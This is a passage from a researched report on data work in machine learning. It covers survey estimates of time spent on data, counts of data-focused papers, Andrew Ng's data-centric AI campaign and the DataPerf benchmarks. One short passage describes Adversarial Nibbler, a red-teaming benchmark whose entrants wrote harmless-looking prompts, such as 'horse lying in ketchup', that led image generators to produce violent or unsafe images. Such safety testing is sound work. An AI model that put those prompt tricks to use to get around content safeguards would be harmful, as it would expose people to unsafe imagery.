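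Other surveys have asked people how they divide their time. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, asked in 2018. Anaconda, which makes software for data scientists, has asked repeatedly. *Data Prep Still Dominates Data Scientists' Time, Survey Finds* reports Anaconda's 2020 results, and 1,966 people in commercial jobs answered the question for its *State of Data Science* (2022). Kalinowski and colleagues used a form that accepted an answer only if the shares of time added up to 100 percent.

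| Survey | Tasks counted as data work | Average share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, 2018 (from Dodds) | Gathering and cleaning | About 26% |
| Anaconda, 2020 | Loading and cleaning | About 45% |
| Anaconda, 2022 | Preparation and cleaning | About 38% |
| Kalinowski and colleagues, 2022 | Collection and pre-processing, including labeling | About 34% |

The best estimate is therefore that data work takes between a quarter and a half of working time, and the 80 percent figure is wrong as an average. Data work still takes more time than models do. Respondents to the 2022 Anaconda survey spent about 26 percent of their time choosing, training and deploying models, and respondents to the survey by Kalinowski and colleagues spent about 16 percent creating them.

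Jobs also differ widely from the average. In *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (2026), 51 people estimated what share of their data work was cleaning and preprocessing. The median was 44 percent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 27 to 100 percent. A developer who has to collect all the data from scratch, as most of those in the cascades study did, may well spend far more time on data than the average.

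All these figures rely on memory. Zhao, Gal and Krishnan (2024), in *A System for Quantifying Data Science Workflows with Fine-Grained Procedural Logging*, built a tool that logs each piece of code as a data scientist runs it, and collected 97 of these logs. People given the same messy dataset found different errors and repaired them in different ways, and for at least one dataset, those who cleaned it differently also reached different conclusions. Cleaning therefore involves judgment and can change the result. The tool could give better estimates of how long data work takes, but it would miss work away from the keyboard. For example, one team in the cascades study had to persuade doctors to make longer recordings because 25 to 30 percent were too short to use.

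Hours spent on data are a poor measure of neglect. A company might spend months cleaning data because it collected the data carelessly. Dodds adds that analysts often come to understand data by working through it, so some of those hours are useful. CrowdFlower's survey may be better evidence of what people like. In it, 57 percent named cleaning and organizing data as the least enjoyable part of the job, and 4 percent named refining algorithms. That fits the remark about model work, although CrowdFlower had a commercial reason to publish the survey.

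### Interviews since 2024

More recent interviews suggest that companies that build language models, at least, now take data more seriously. In *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) interviewed ten people at Google who worked with datasets for these models. All ten named data quality as their biggest challenge, and one described a shift away from caring mainly about the volume of data.

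Their methods had not caught up with their priorities. All ten checked data by looking over examples in a spreadsheet, and one read the first ten and perhaps some from the middle. A person who refined models said that modelers assumed the data team had fixed everything, and looked at the data only if the trained model behaved oddly. Another said that many teams contributed small datasets to the training mixture and nobody really reviewed them. All ten worked at one rich company and were chosen because they worked with data, so their interviews cannot show how widely priorities have changed.

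Gopinath and colleagues came closer to repeating the cascades study. They interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organizations between April and June 2026, and nine of the 16 worked on cars and other safety-critical systems. Data problems still spread from one stage to the next, even in organizations with mature methods.

Neglect was only part of the reason for data cascades. Older driving software had separate parts for seeing, planning and steering, so engineers could find the part that had failed. Newer software may use one model to turn camera images directly into movements of the car, which makes it hard to tell whether the images, the training data or the model caused a mistake. Each team also looked after only its own data source, model or check, and nobody was responsible for the whole chain.

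Some organizations had responded by using models to check the data. One engineer's team trained a model on all its labeled driving data, then rechecked the sequences where the model made unusually large errors. This finds mistakes that people would never have time to look for, but like the gearbox check, it misses labeling errors that the model has also learned, and those labels are then used in training again.

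## Counts of papers: how much published research is about data

People often say that 99 percent of published machine learning research is about models and 1 percent is about data. That figure comes from one man who skimmed 100 abstracts. Counts with a stated method put the share about data between 2 and 28 percent. Much of the difference depends on how the counters classified papers that present both a dataset and a model.

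### Where the 99 percent comes from

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team and the online course provider Coursera, gave the figure in a March 2021 talk at a conference held by Scale AI, a company that sells data labeling. A blog post by the software company Roboflow (2021) places the talk in the week of March 27.

Ng (2021) said in *From Big Data to Good Data with Andrew Ng* that he had skimmed the abstracts of the 100 most recent machine learning papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a conference or journal accepts them. He found 99 papers about models and one about data augmentation, which means making altered copies of existing examples, such as mirror images of photographs. He called the skimming "very informal" and the sample "very loose". He did not list the papers or give a rule for sorting them, so nobody can repeat the count.

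A sample of 100 papers is also too small to measure a low share precisely. If 3 percent of all machine learning papers were about data, a random 100 would contain one such paper or none about a fifth of the time. If 5 percent were, this would happen only about 4 percent of the time, so a random sample with Ng's result would at least be evidence that the share was low. But Ng took the newest papers, which probably all appeared within a few days of each other.

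The sorting is a bigger problem. Machine learning papers also include theory, surveys and studies of how existing models behave, which fit neither "models" nor "data". Some of Ng's 99 papers were probably of these kinds. If so, he found only that 99 percent were not about data. Augmentation is also a doubtful example of data work, since a program does it to data that someone has already collected, so a stricter counter might have found no data papers.

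People soon repeated the figure without Ng's warnings. Towards Data Science's *What is MLOps and Why We Should Care*, a viewer's summary of another of Ng's talks, gives the 99 percent and the 1 percent but leaves out the number of papers and the informal method. Ng may have doubted the figure himself. His letter *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2* (2021), published on the day of a talk for his education company, DeepLearning.AI, makes the same argument without it.

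### Counts with a published method

Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *The Nature of NLP*, counted sentences instead of papers. They read the abstracts of 1,995 papers published between 1974 and 2024 in natural language processing (NLP), the part of the field that works with human language, and gave each sentence that stated a contribution one or more of eight labels. Two annotators labeled 100 of the papers independently, and their agreement was 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. New methods received 27.2 percent of the labels, new datasets 2.2 percent, and new knowledge about datasets, such as a previously undescribed property, 5.1 percent.

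These are shares of labels, and the share of papers is probably higher. The abstracts had 5,890 contribution sentences, and 57.6 percent of them received more than one label. That makes at least 9,280 or so labels (5,890 × 1.576), and 2.2 percent of that is about 200. If each came from a different abstract, about one paper in ten introduced a dataset. The true share is lower if abstracts often describe the same dataset in two sentences, and higher if many sentences had three labels.

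Pramanick and colleagues then trained a model to apply the labels to 28,937 papers and found that dataset contributions had risen steadily since the 1990s. Method contributions also rose, so the gap may not have narrowed.

*The Rise of AfricaNLP* surveys research on African languages, for which little data exists. Its 2025 count uses the same eight labels on 1,902 papers. New datasets were not among the two rarest kinds of contribution, which had 5.3 and 4.3 percent, so their share must be above 5.3 percent, more than twice that in the general sample. The comparison is rough because language models helped with the labeling, but it makes sense that researchers publish more datasets where fewer exist.

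The highest share comes from *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether reviewers treat papers differently depending on the language studied. It used a language model to sort papers from recent NLP conferences by kind of contribution, allowing several kinds per paper. Of 15,645 reviews, 4,423 (28 percent) were of papers that contributed data or benchmarks, and 4,544 (29 percent) were of papers that contributed models.

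These near-equal counts understate model work, because a separate category for applications and systems had another 7,613 reviews, and much of that is also model work. The count is of reviews, so a paper with four public reviews counts four times, and most of the papers with public reviews had been accepted. The language model's labels matched a human's exactly for 82 of 100 test papers. Even with these faults, the result is hard to reconcile with the 1 percent figure. Recent NLP papers commonly contribute data, at least as one contribution among several.

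Barkhordar and colleagues also found that data papers had the highest rate of unfair criticism about language, 2.19 percent of reviews against 0.66 percent for modeling papers. A dataset usually covers particular languages, while researchers can present a new model as suitable for any language. Both rates are low, but the difference is a small added disadvantage for data papers.

Larger studies of the field seldom separate papers about data from papers about models. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences but sorted them by subject, so a paper introducing a set of labeled photographs and one introducing a network for recognizing photographs would both count as computer vision.

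### A worked example: relation extraction

Relation extraction is the task of finding facts in text and storing them in a fixed form. From "Henri Matisse lived in Nice for many years", a program should produce the two names and the relation "lived in". *A systematic review of relation extraction task since the emergence of Transformers* (Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues, 2025) collected papers on this task from 2019 to 2024 by running 2,160 automated queries across nine digital libraries. Of the 3,894 papers found, 3,567 (91.6 percent) proposed models, 250 (6.4 percent) presented datasets and 77 were surveys.

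But some papers present a new model and a new dataset together. The reviewers' rule was to annotate such a paper twice, once in each group. If they already did so in the first count, the total includes some papers twice, and the share of papers with a dataset is slightly higher than 6.4 percent. It could not be higher than 6.9 percent, even if all 250 dataset papers also presented a model. If each paper went into only one group at first, a dataset could be hidden in any of the 3,567 model papers. Let *r* be the fraction of model papers that also release a dataset which the count missed. Then

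share of papers with a dataset = (250 + 3,567*r*) / 3,894.

The value of *r* is unknown, so the values in this table are only examples. The first row is based on the opposite kind of strict definition, which counts a paper as data research only if it has no new model.

| Rule and assumption | Data papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets without a new model, if half of the 250 also had one | 125 of 3,769 | 3.3% |
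| The original count | 250 of 3,894 | 6.4% |
| Any new dataset, if 5% of model papers also had one | 428 of 3,894 | 11.0% |
| Any new dataset, if 10% did | 607 of 3,894 | 15.6% |
| Any new dataset, if 20% did | 963 of 3,894 | 24.7% |

A modest change in the counting rule can therefore double or halve the share of papers about data. It can't easily reverse the conclusion that model papers are far more common, because datasets would appear in half of all papers only if almost half of the model papers contained an uncounted dataset.

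The share also depends on which papers a reviewer leaves out. Ringwald and colleagues filtered their collection by language, access, peer review and similar criteria, which left 1,476 models, 75 datasets and 48 surveys and lowered the dataset share to 4.7 percent. They then kept only influential work, which left 104 models, 64 datasets and 34 surveys and raised the dataset share to 32 percent. Someone who read only the final numbers might think that a third of the research was about data.

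Model papers and datasets had to meet different criteria, so this comparison doesn't establish that dataset papers are few but unusually influential. A model paper had to appear in a leading journal or conference and receive at least one citation a year. A dataset qualified if at least two of the selected model papers used it, or if it extended a dataset that had already qualified.

### What one label per paper hides

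Many automatic counts allow only one label per paper, and the usual rule favors models. *LINEAGE* (2026), a benchmark about how AI papers build on earlier ones, uses a language model to sort papers into methods, benchmarks, surveys and others. Any paper with a new method counts as a method paper, even if it also introduces a dataset. A paper counts as a benchmark only if its main contribution is a dataset or an evaluation and it has no new method. This is a reasonable way to settle doubtful cases, but it gives only a minimum count of data papers.

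*The Scientific Contribution Graph* (Jansen, 2026) shows that giving a paper a single label can hide much of what it contributed. Jansen used a language model to list the separate contributions of 655,000 papers in many sciences, finding about nine per paper, and linked each contribution to the later ones that built on it. One example is a 2021 paper about explaining answers to elementary science questions, which introduced a dataset of explanations, called EntailmentBank, and a model that writes such explanations. By Jansen's count, 774 later contributions built on the dataset, directly or through other work, and 96 built on the model. *LINEAGE*'s rule would classify the paper as a method paper.

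Other researchers leave out dataset papers. *Sci-Reasoning* (Liu, Harmon and Zhang, 2026) studied where new ideas in AI research come from, using 3,819 papers that three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) selected for special presentation between 2023 and 2025. It excluded dataset and benchmark papers, along with surveys and position papers, to study "methodological and conceptual innovations rather than resource contributions". A language model then named the main way of thinking behind each remaining paper. This was the engineering of data and evaluations for 5.4 percent of the papers, and improving or selecting training data for another 2.1 percent.

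About one in 13 papers was mainly about data or evaluation, even after Liu and colleagues removed the papers that were openly about datasets. The 5.4 percent figure is not an estimate of how much data research exists, because it leaves out those papers, which are the largest group. Liu and colleagues want their collection to help train AI systems that do research, and without the dataset papers, those systems would see few examples of people who made progress by building a dataset.

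### Data research in other fields

Counts of machine learning papers also miss data research published elsewhere. The Language Resources and Evaluation Conference (LREC), held since 1998, is for people who build collections of text and speech and test systems on them. The ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, lists LREC separately from the events of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Pramanick and colleagues sampled only the association's events, so their 2.2 percent figure excludes the conference where one would most expect to find new datasets.

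Work on labeling also has its own conference, HCOMP, where crowdsourcing researchers study how to divide a task among many people, how much to pay them and how to combine their answers. Database researchers have worked for decades on finding errors and on merging records that describe the same person. Survey methodologists study how the wording and order of questions change the answers, which is very close to studying how labeling instructions change labels. None of these researchers needed to train a new model to publish this work, and few would have called it machine learning.

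Education research also has incomplete records of its datasets. For *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), Švábenský, Flanagan and colleagues read all 1,125 papers that three conferences on educational data published from 2020 to 2024. They found 172 open datasets in 204 of the papers, and 143 of those datasets had not appeared in any earlier survey. If specialists missed most of the datasets in their own small field, a count across all of machine learning probably misses many more.

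Some data research in machine learning went by another name. In *The Road to Software 2.0 or Data-Centric AI*, Stanford's Hazy Research group recalls that around 2016 it was already arguing that training data drove progress in AI, and building systems on that idea. It called the approach "Software 2.0". The name "data-centric AI" came later, so a search for it would miss the early papers. In a retrospective for the Stanford AI Lab, the group writes that this research had been at the core of AI progress for some time.

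This older research weakens the claim that nobody studied data, but it does less to answer the complaint that data work earned too little credit. A machine learning researcher in 2015 could have read HCOMP papers on crowdsourcing, but a hiring committee that mostly counted NeurIPS papers would have given less weight to publishing at HCOMP.

### A few datasets from a few institutions

A count of new datasets does not show how many of them researchers use. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined this with records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers working on the same task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, except in NLP. Researchers also often used datasets made for a different task. Datasets from 12 institutions, most of them elite and Western, accounted for more than half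 of the roughly 43,000 uses in the records.

The records cover only papers that the website's contributors linked to a dataset, so popular benchmarks may be somewhat overrepresented. But a similar pattern appears in the much smaller field of neuromorphic engineering, where engineers build sensors and computers that imitate nervous systems, such as cameras that record only changes in brightness. Cohen and Marcireau (2026), in *LAND*, found 423 datasets for such devices, and the number of new ones grew very fast after 2021. The typical paper that cited any of these datasets cited only one.

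Cohen and Marcireau measured how unevenly citations are spread across datasets using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure wealth inequality. It is 0 if all datasets receive equal numbers of citations and close to 1 if a single dataset receives them all. It reached 0.65 in 2025, the highest value so far. Yet many papers in the field still end by calling for more data, which Cohen and Marcireau attribute partly to how hard existing datasets are to find, download and understand.

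The number of new neuromorphic datasets fell in 2025, while the number of papers citing such datasets fell much less. This may mean that researchers are turning from collecting data to processing it, but the count ended before the year did, so the difference may mean nothing.

These results suggest that publishing more dataset papers may not be enough to end the neglect of data. If most new datasets find few users, many of the extra papers would not change what anyone trains or tests on. But people who choose a dataset because everyone else uses it are also neglecting data, because they are not checking whether it suits their problem.

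### What papers report about their data

For *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2020), Geiger, Yu and colleagues read 164 papers in which researchers had trained models to classify Twitter posts. They recorded whether each paper reported who the labelers were, what instructions or training they received, whether several people labeled the same posts, how much they agreed, and how much crowd workers were paid. Some papers gave most of these details, and others did not even report who had done the labeling.

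Geiger and colleagues point out that labeling closely resembles content analysis, a method in which social scientists sort texts into categories by written rules. Social scientists have long had standards for doing and reporting this work, but many people applying machine learning did not follow them. The sample covers one kind of application on one website, though the researchers later repeated the study with papers from many more disciplines.

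In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) analyzed 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers line by line and identified 59 values that researchers present as good about their work. The most common were performance, generalization (doing well on new examples), quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work, and novelty. Careful data collection is not among these six. Only 15 percent of the papers connected their project to a societal need, and 1 percent discussed possible harm.

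These papers are highly cited, so they are better evidence of what the field rewarded than of what it usually produced. The newest are from 2019, before the recent wave of complaints about data. Someone who made a better dataset could still claim most of the six values, but performance and efficiency are easier to claim for a model.

NeurIPS and ICML now have tracks for position papers, which defend an opinion. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) found that 44 of 191 such papers in 2025 criticized an existing benchmark, and three released a dataset. The small number of datasets is unsurprising because position papers are meant to argue. But 23 percent is a large share for one kind of complaint, which suggests that many researchers now take the quality of test data seriously enough to write about it.

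### What share would count as neglect

Researchers have not agreed on what share of papers should be about data, so a share of 1 percent or 28 percent isn't necessarily neglect. A low share can be sensible because many researchers can reuse one dataset. If each new dataset paper supports *m* papers about models, dataset papers will make up 1/(1 + *m*) of dataset and model papers combined.

In relation extraction, there were about 14 model papers for each dataset paper, so dataset papers made up about 7 percent of the two combined. In neuromorphic engineering, about 14 papers cited a dataset for every new dataset, but this is a different measure and the match is probably a coincidence. If a field needed a new dataset after every five model papers, the right share of dataset papers would be 17 percent.

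The right value of *m* depends on how long a dataset stays useful. Hardt's evidence that models keep nearly the same ranking on new test sets supports a high value. A dataset needs replacing sooner if it is too easy, contains mistakes, or covers only a few languages. So a share of data papers that is fine for a mature task in English may be far too low for a task in Yoruba for which nobody has collected the data yet.

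There is no strong reason for the share of papers about data to match the share of working time spent on it, because much data work is routine, such as fixing dates in a spreadsheet, and teaches other people nothing new. Matching working time would also be a much higher standard. The best surveys suggest that data work takes between a quarter and a half of practitioners' hours, and of the counts here, only the 28 percent from NLP reviews falls in that range.

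Comparing counts between years is more useful, if the same rule is used each time, because the rule's errors matter less when they are similar every year. Liu and colleagues found that the share of their selected papers about engineering data and evaluations grew modestly, to 6.6 percent in 2025. NeurIPS's counts of papers in its dataset track also allow comparison between years. Neither set of counts can show how much data research would be enough.

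Geiger's question avoids the problem because it has an obvious target. Anyone who trains a model on human labels can report who made them and how, whether the paper is about data or models, so the share of these papers that do should be at or near 100 percent.

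## The 2021 campaign for data-centric AI

Andrew Ng started the campaign in March 2021 with the talk in which he gave the 99 percent figure. He urged people who build AI for practical uses to keep the model fixed and improve the data, an approach he called *data-centric AI*. Under the usual *model-centric* approach, they keep the data fixed and improve the model. He then ran a contest in which entrants could change only the data, and other researchers created benchmarks and a journal based on the same idea.

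### Ng's argument and the steel plant

Ng thought that for many practical uses, the neural networks anyone could download for free were already good enough. His advice was mainly for people with small datasets. In *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, he put the upper limit for a small dataset at about 10,000 examples.

MIT Sloan's *Why it's time for 'data-centric artificial intelligence'* reports the economic side of Ng's argument. An internet company can serve all its users with one model, but every factory makes something different and may need its own. He saw tens of thousands of possible projects worth $1 million to $5 million each, and nobody could hire enough machine learning engineers to build them all. Factory staff can't design a neural network, but they know what a defect looks like, so with the right tools they could improve the data themselves.

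Ng's main example was a steel plant that worked with Landing AI, a company he runs, to find 39 types of defect in sheets of steel. *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (Ng, 2021) describes the project. The system was 76 percent accurate, and the plant wanted 90 percent. Several teams spent months trying other model designs and settings without improving accuracy. A Landing AI engineer then worked on the data for about two weeks and raised accuracy above 90 percent. In the March talk, Ng had put the gain at 16.9 percentage points.

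One type of defect was specks of lubricant, which appeared in about 30 of roughly 10,000 images. Two people had labeled the specks by drawing boxes around them, each in a different but reasonable way. The engineer noticed the difference and asked one labeler to change.

The specks illustrate Ng's idea, but they cannot account for most of the gain. The 30 images were 0.3 percent of the dataset. Even if the score weighted all 39 defect types equally, a perfect result on one type would add at most 2.6 points. The engineer probably fixed many other things that Ng did not describe.

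### Why conflicting labels do more harm in small datasets

Ng said that when he worked with 100 million images at large internet companies, he could feed noisy data to an algorithm and let the errors average out, but that doesn't work with 50 images.

Suppose a factory wants its model to call a certain mark on a pill a "chip". One inspector calls it a chip and another calls it a scratch. Suppose also that the model simply learns whichever name is more common among its training images of the mark. If each of *n* images has a 60 percent chance of going to the first inspector, the chance that the model learns the wrong name is the chance that fewer than half of the labels say "chip":

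P(wrong) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k below n/2.

| Training images of the mark | Both inspectors say "chip" | First inspector labels 60% | Each labels half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 32% | 50% |
| 25 | 0% | 15% | 50% |
| 101 | 0% | 2% | 50% |
| 1,001 | 0% | almost 0% | 50% |

Five consistent labels work better than 101 labels split 60 to 40. Adding more data does not help if the inspectors each label an equal share of the images.

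Conflicting labels also affect the test score. If the same two inspectors labeled the test images in the 60 to 40 proportion, a model that always answers "chip" would score only about 60 percent on this mark, and no change to the model could reliably beat that. This may be why months of model work at the steel plant achieved nothing. Some of the 16.9-point gain could also have come from cleaner test labels rather than a better model. Ng did not say whether the engineer corrected the test images.

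Averaging can also give a bad answer. If one person draws boxes 20 pixels wide around a speck and another draws them 40 pixels wide, a model with plenty of data may predict a width of 30, which neither of them would have drawn.

Ng gave a more general argument from learning theory. If every label follows a fixed rule, such as calling a pill defective when its scratch is longer than 2.5 millimeters, a model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of training examples. If the labels follow no fixed rule, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many examples instead of 10 times as many. The slower rate is the worst case, and it applies only to the error above what the best possible rule would make. The table's 60 to 40 split is a milder case, in which more data helps quickly.

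Ng preferred to have two people label the same images to find out where they disagreed, rather than take a majority vote as ImageNet's team did. They would then agree on a rule and add it to the written instructions, with pictures of borderline cases. He said that almost any standard is usually better than none. That is true for the model, but the factory also needs the right standard. If the inspectors agree to pass pills with dangerously long scratches, the model will learn to pass them too.

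### A contest with a fixed model

Landing AI and DeepLearning.AI, Ng's education company, announced the Data-Centric AI Competition in June 2021. Entrants received about 2,900 images of handwritten Roman numerals from 1 to 10, many of them noisy or mislabeled. They could correct, remove and add images, up to a total of 10,000, and they chose how to split them between training and validation. The organizers trained the same neural network on every submission and tested it on 2,420 hidden images.

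Ng (2021) reported in *Congrats to the Data-Centric Competition Winners!* that 489 people and teams submitted 2,458 datasets. The network scored 64.4 percent with the original images and between 86.034 and 86.405 percent with those of the three best entrants. About nine test images separated first place from third, so the order of the three means little. *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022) gives a slightly lower best score, 85.8 percent, and puts human accuracy at 90.2 percent. With either best score, changes to the data closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the network's original accuracy and human accuracy.

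One of the three, Divakar Roy, explains in *How I Won the First Data-centric AI Competition* how he separated the numerals from the noise behind them, then bent, stretched and sheared them and varied their edges to imitate different brush pressures. He put the altered numerals back on their own backgrounds or, for very noisy images, on backgrounds from other images. He also corrected labels by hand and removed near-copies and ambiguous images. Another winning team, Innotescus, removed noisy images, fixed wrong labels and set rules for ambiguous ones, according to *How We Won the First Data-Centric AI Competition*. Cavusoglu, Eryuksel and Altinuc (2021) added more examples of the numerals that were hardest for their model.

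Automatic methods for selecting and altering images did best, according to Mazumder and colleagues, although the organizers had expected entrants to gain most by finding and fixing bad labels. The contest therefore gave only weak support to the lesson of the steel plant, that consistent labels matter most. It also could not show that data work beats model work, because there was no parallel contest in which entrants kept the numerals and changed the network. The size of the gain partly reflects how bad the original images were.

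The format was expensive too, because the organizers had to train a network for every submitted dataset.

### DataPerf's five benchmarks

DataPerf turned the contest into a set of benchmarks. MLCommons, a nonprofit group with more than 50 member companies and academics, runs it. For most tasks, the organizers fixed the model, the training settings and the scoring rule, and entrants chose only the training data. The baseline results in the table come from MLCommons and Mazumder and colleagues, and the winning results come from MLCommons.

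| Benchmark | What entrants submitted | Baseline | Best result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting speech | A small set of training clips | F1 of 42.23 | F1 of 46.76 |
| Selecting photographs | Training sets for three objects | No separate baseline | F1 of 81.00 |
| Cleaning labels | A method for ordering images to check | 15.54% of images checked | 11.58% of images checked |
| Buying data | Amounts to buy from each seller | 75.1% accuracy | 76.45% accuracy |
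| Adversarial Nibbler | Harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe images | None | Still open when the others ended |

For the speech benchmark, entrants chose at most 25 or 60 clips per language to train a model to recognize five words in English, Portuguese or Indonesian. A program had cut the clips out of longer recordings and sometimes cut them badly, so a clip of "weather" might contain only "weathe-". The winner, the software company Cleanlab, used models to predict each clip's label, much as in the gearbox check, and rejected clips whose labels were unlikely according to the predictions.

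In the photograph benchmark, entrants chose training photographs for models that recognize cupcakes, hawks and sushi. Paolo Climaco, a doctoral student in Bonn, won. When he chose photographs that did not show the object, he repeatedly added the one least like those he already had, so that a small set covered many kinds of scene. Mazumder and colleagues list the three best entries as their baselines, so readers cannot tell from the scores how much better those entries were than a simple method.

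For the cleaning benchmark, the organizers corrupted some labels and asked entrants which images to check first. After each check, the server restored the correct label and retrained the model. The score was the share of images checked before the model reached 95 percent of the accuracy it would have with clean labels. Checking images in random order scored 51.75 percent.

The baseline, DataScope, estimated the *Shapley value* of each image, which is its average contribution to the model's accuracy. Let *v(S)* be the accuracy of a model trained on a set of images *S*. The value of image *i* is the average of

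v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

over every possible order of adding the images, where *S* contains the images added before *i*. Suppose that accuracy is 50 percent without any images and 70 percent with either or both of two identical images. Whichever comes first adds 20 points and the other adds nothing, so each is worth 10. A mislabeled image can have a negative value. Exact values require training on every subset of the images, which is impossible for a large dataset, so DataScope approximates them. The winner, the company Akridata, combined such values with a check for uneven numbers of examples and repeatedly looked for images that the model misclassified.

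In the buying benchmark, entrants had a budget to spend among several sellers in each of five simulated markets. They saw five examples from each seller, summary statistics and the prices. Two teams shared first place. Feiyang Kang of Virginia Tech chose purchases that would match the kind of data in the evaluation set and reached 76.17 percent. A Columbia University team reached 76.45 percent by submitting repeatedly until it found the best single seller to spend its whole budget on. The rules allowed this, but MLCommons said it was not a practical method, since a real buyer cannot buy everything first and then choose. Buying evenly from every seller gave an average of 75.1 percent across the five markets. If MLCommons averaged the winners' scores in the same way, they beat this baseline by only about one point.

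Adversarial Nibbler was the only one of the five in which entrants made new examples. They wrote prompts that looked safe but led image generators to produce unsafe pictures. For example, the prompt "horse lying in ketchup" produced violent images. Trained raters checked the results. Entrants earned credit for the number of unsafe pictures their prompts produced and for using varied methods.

### What a fixed model can and cannot score

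With these benchmarks, researchers can show that one dataset is better than another, as they could for models with MNIST, because only the data differs between entrants. This works well for selecting, cleaning and valuing data, because the organizers already have a pool of examples and know the right answers.

This kind of benchmark doesn't work for deciding what to collect, because whoever made the test set has already decided what matters. The wildlife team from the data cascades study might not have scored any higher on it by recording the missing poaching attacks. A dataset of truck gears would get no credit on a test of car gears, even if a workshop badly needed it.

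The cleaning benchmark also leaves out the hardest part of Ng's steel example, which was getting two people to agree on how to draw the boxes when neither way was wrong. The benchmark's server already had a correct label for every image. Zha and colleagues make a related criticism of DataPerf's original list of tasks, which left out labeling. The list included making test sets, but only by choosing from existing examples.

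A good result may also depend on the model the organizers chose. To save computing, the speech and cleaning benchmarks used simple classifiers on features that a larger network had already extracted. A set of 25 clips that suits such a classifier may not suit another model. Mazumder and colleagues planned another division in which entrants would submit an algorithm for the organizers to run on data the entrants had never seen. That would test whether the method works on other data and stop entrants from searching for a single dataset that happens to score well.

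### Objections and replies

Critics could fairly object that Ng had something to sell. Landing AI makes the inspection tools that the engineer used to find the conflicting boxes. Ng was also pleased to point out that Snorkel AI and Scale AI, which both sell ways of labeling data, soon put "data-centric AI" or a similar message on their homepages. Some of DataPerf's participants had commercial interests too. Cleanlab sells data-cleaning software, and the chief scientist who led its winning team also co-wrote the DataPerf paper.

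Ng's argument could be right despite his commercial interest, and the Hazy Research group had made it about five years earlier. That group was not entirely neutral either, since Snorkel AI grew out of its work. The product teams that Holstein and colleagues surveyed had less reason to promote the idea, and collecting more data was the remedy they had most often tried for unfair models.

A harder objection to answer is that the campaign offered little evidence. Ng did not publish the steel images or explain what the model teams had tried, so nobody can check whether they had tried the right things. He mentioned two other inspection projects only in passing. Hazy Research's retrospective for the Stanford AI Lab is also hard to check. It attributes benchmark gains of roughly ten points after 2017 to augmentation, cheaper labels and other data methods, and a few tenths of a point to better models,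 but it gives only round numbers and does not list the benchmarks.

The published gearbox study by Bauer and colleagues only partly supports Ng, because the choice of model design made little difference but a new training objective helped. Ng's advice is therefore reasonable for a small inspection project with doubtful labels, but the evidence does not show that data work usually adds more than model work.

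Some researchers also wondered what was new about data-centric AI, since machine learning has always meant learning from data. Oala and colleagues open their editorial with this objection and answer that researchers alternate between designing an algorithm to apply to the data and going back to the data to find out how to build a better one. "Data-centric" refers to the second activity. Zha and colleagues add that researchers on a "data-driven" project may use plenty of data and still put all their effort into the model.

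Both replies concede that much of the work was old. Zha and colleagues write that researchers had spent decades studying feature selection, or choosing which measurements a model should use. They also count writing better prompts for a language model as data-centric AI, a use of the term so broad that it could cover almost anything except changing the model. Ng made the more modest claim that people had long found data problems through skill or luck and now needed tools and routines to find them reliably.

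### The competition, DataPerf and DMLR by 2026

Ng hoped that the competition would lead to further benchmarks, and DataPerf was the main result. After DataPerf's first round, MLCommons promised to announce challenges for 2024 soon. It then merged DataPerf with Dynabench, a platform where people look for examples that fool current models, to form a working group on data-centric research. The code repository, MLCommons' *DataPerf*, describes only the 2023 challenges, which suggests that there was no comparable second round. The working group's page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, lists finding a sustainable way to fund its research as one of the group's goals.

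Other organizers kept using the format. DataComp applied it to very large collections of web data. Oumi, an AI company, reported on a contest in which entrants chose training data for a model that answers questions about images. The original model scored 38.83 percent, and the winning team from the University of Hawaii raised this to 46.12 percent.

The Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research (DMLR) began taking submissions in October 2023. Its founders wrote in their announcement that NeurIPS considered dataset papers only once a year and had rejected more than 60 percent of them in 2022, which left many authors waiting a year to try again. They wanted the journal to publish both finished datasets and research on methods for making data.

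The journal's second volume has 13 papers from 2025, and its third already has 35 from 2026. About three quarters of those 35 present a new dataset or benchmark, so papers on methods are still the minority.

Two of the 2026 papers continue what DataPerf started. The benchmark *CleanPatrick* uses real label errors instead of artificial ones. It is based on 496,377 judgments by 933 medical crowd workers about a public set of skin photographs, with the results reviewed by experts. Methods for finding near-duplicates worked well, but finding wrong diagnoses remained difficult. *Wake Vision*, by several of DataPerf's organizers, is a dataset of almost six million images for person detection on very small devices. In a contest to improve it, one entrant's method reduced the estimated share of wrong labels in the dataset's larger training set from 15.2 to 9.8 percent, for far less than the $600,000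 that relabeling by hand would have cost.

Workshops brought the community together more often than contests did. Ng helped to organize one at NeurIPS in December 2021, and others followed at ICML in 2022 and 2023. The fourth and fifth took place in 2024, at ICLR and ICML (DMLR, 2024). Ng had begun with factories that had 50 pictures of a defect, but much of the later research was about models trained on billions of web pages. *Data-centric Machine Learning Research (DMLR)*, by Mahdi, Schmidt and colleagues, gives the theme of the fifth workshop as datasets for foundation models, which are large general models such as those behind chatbots. A separate workshop at ICLR 2026, DATA-FM, also covered data for such models.

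## Label errors in ten benchmark test sets

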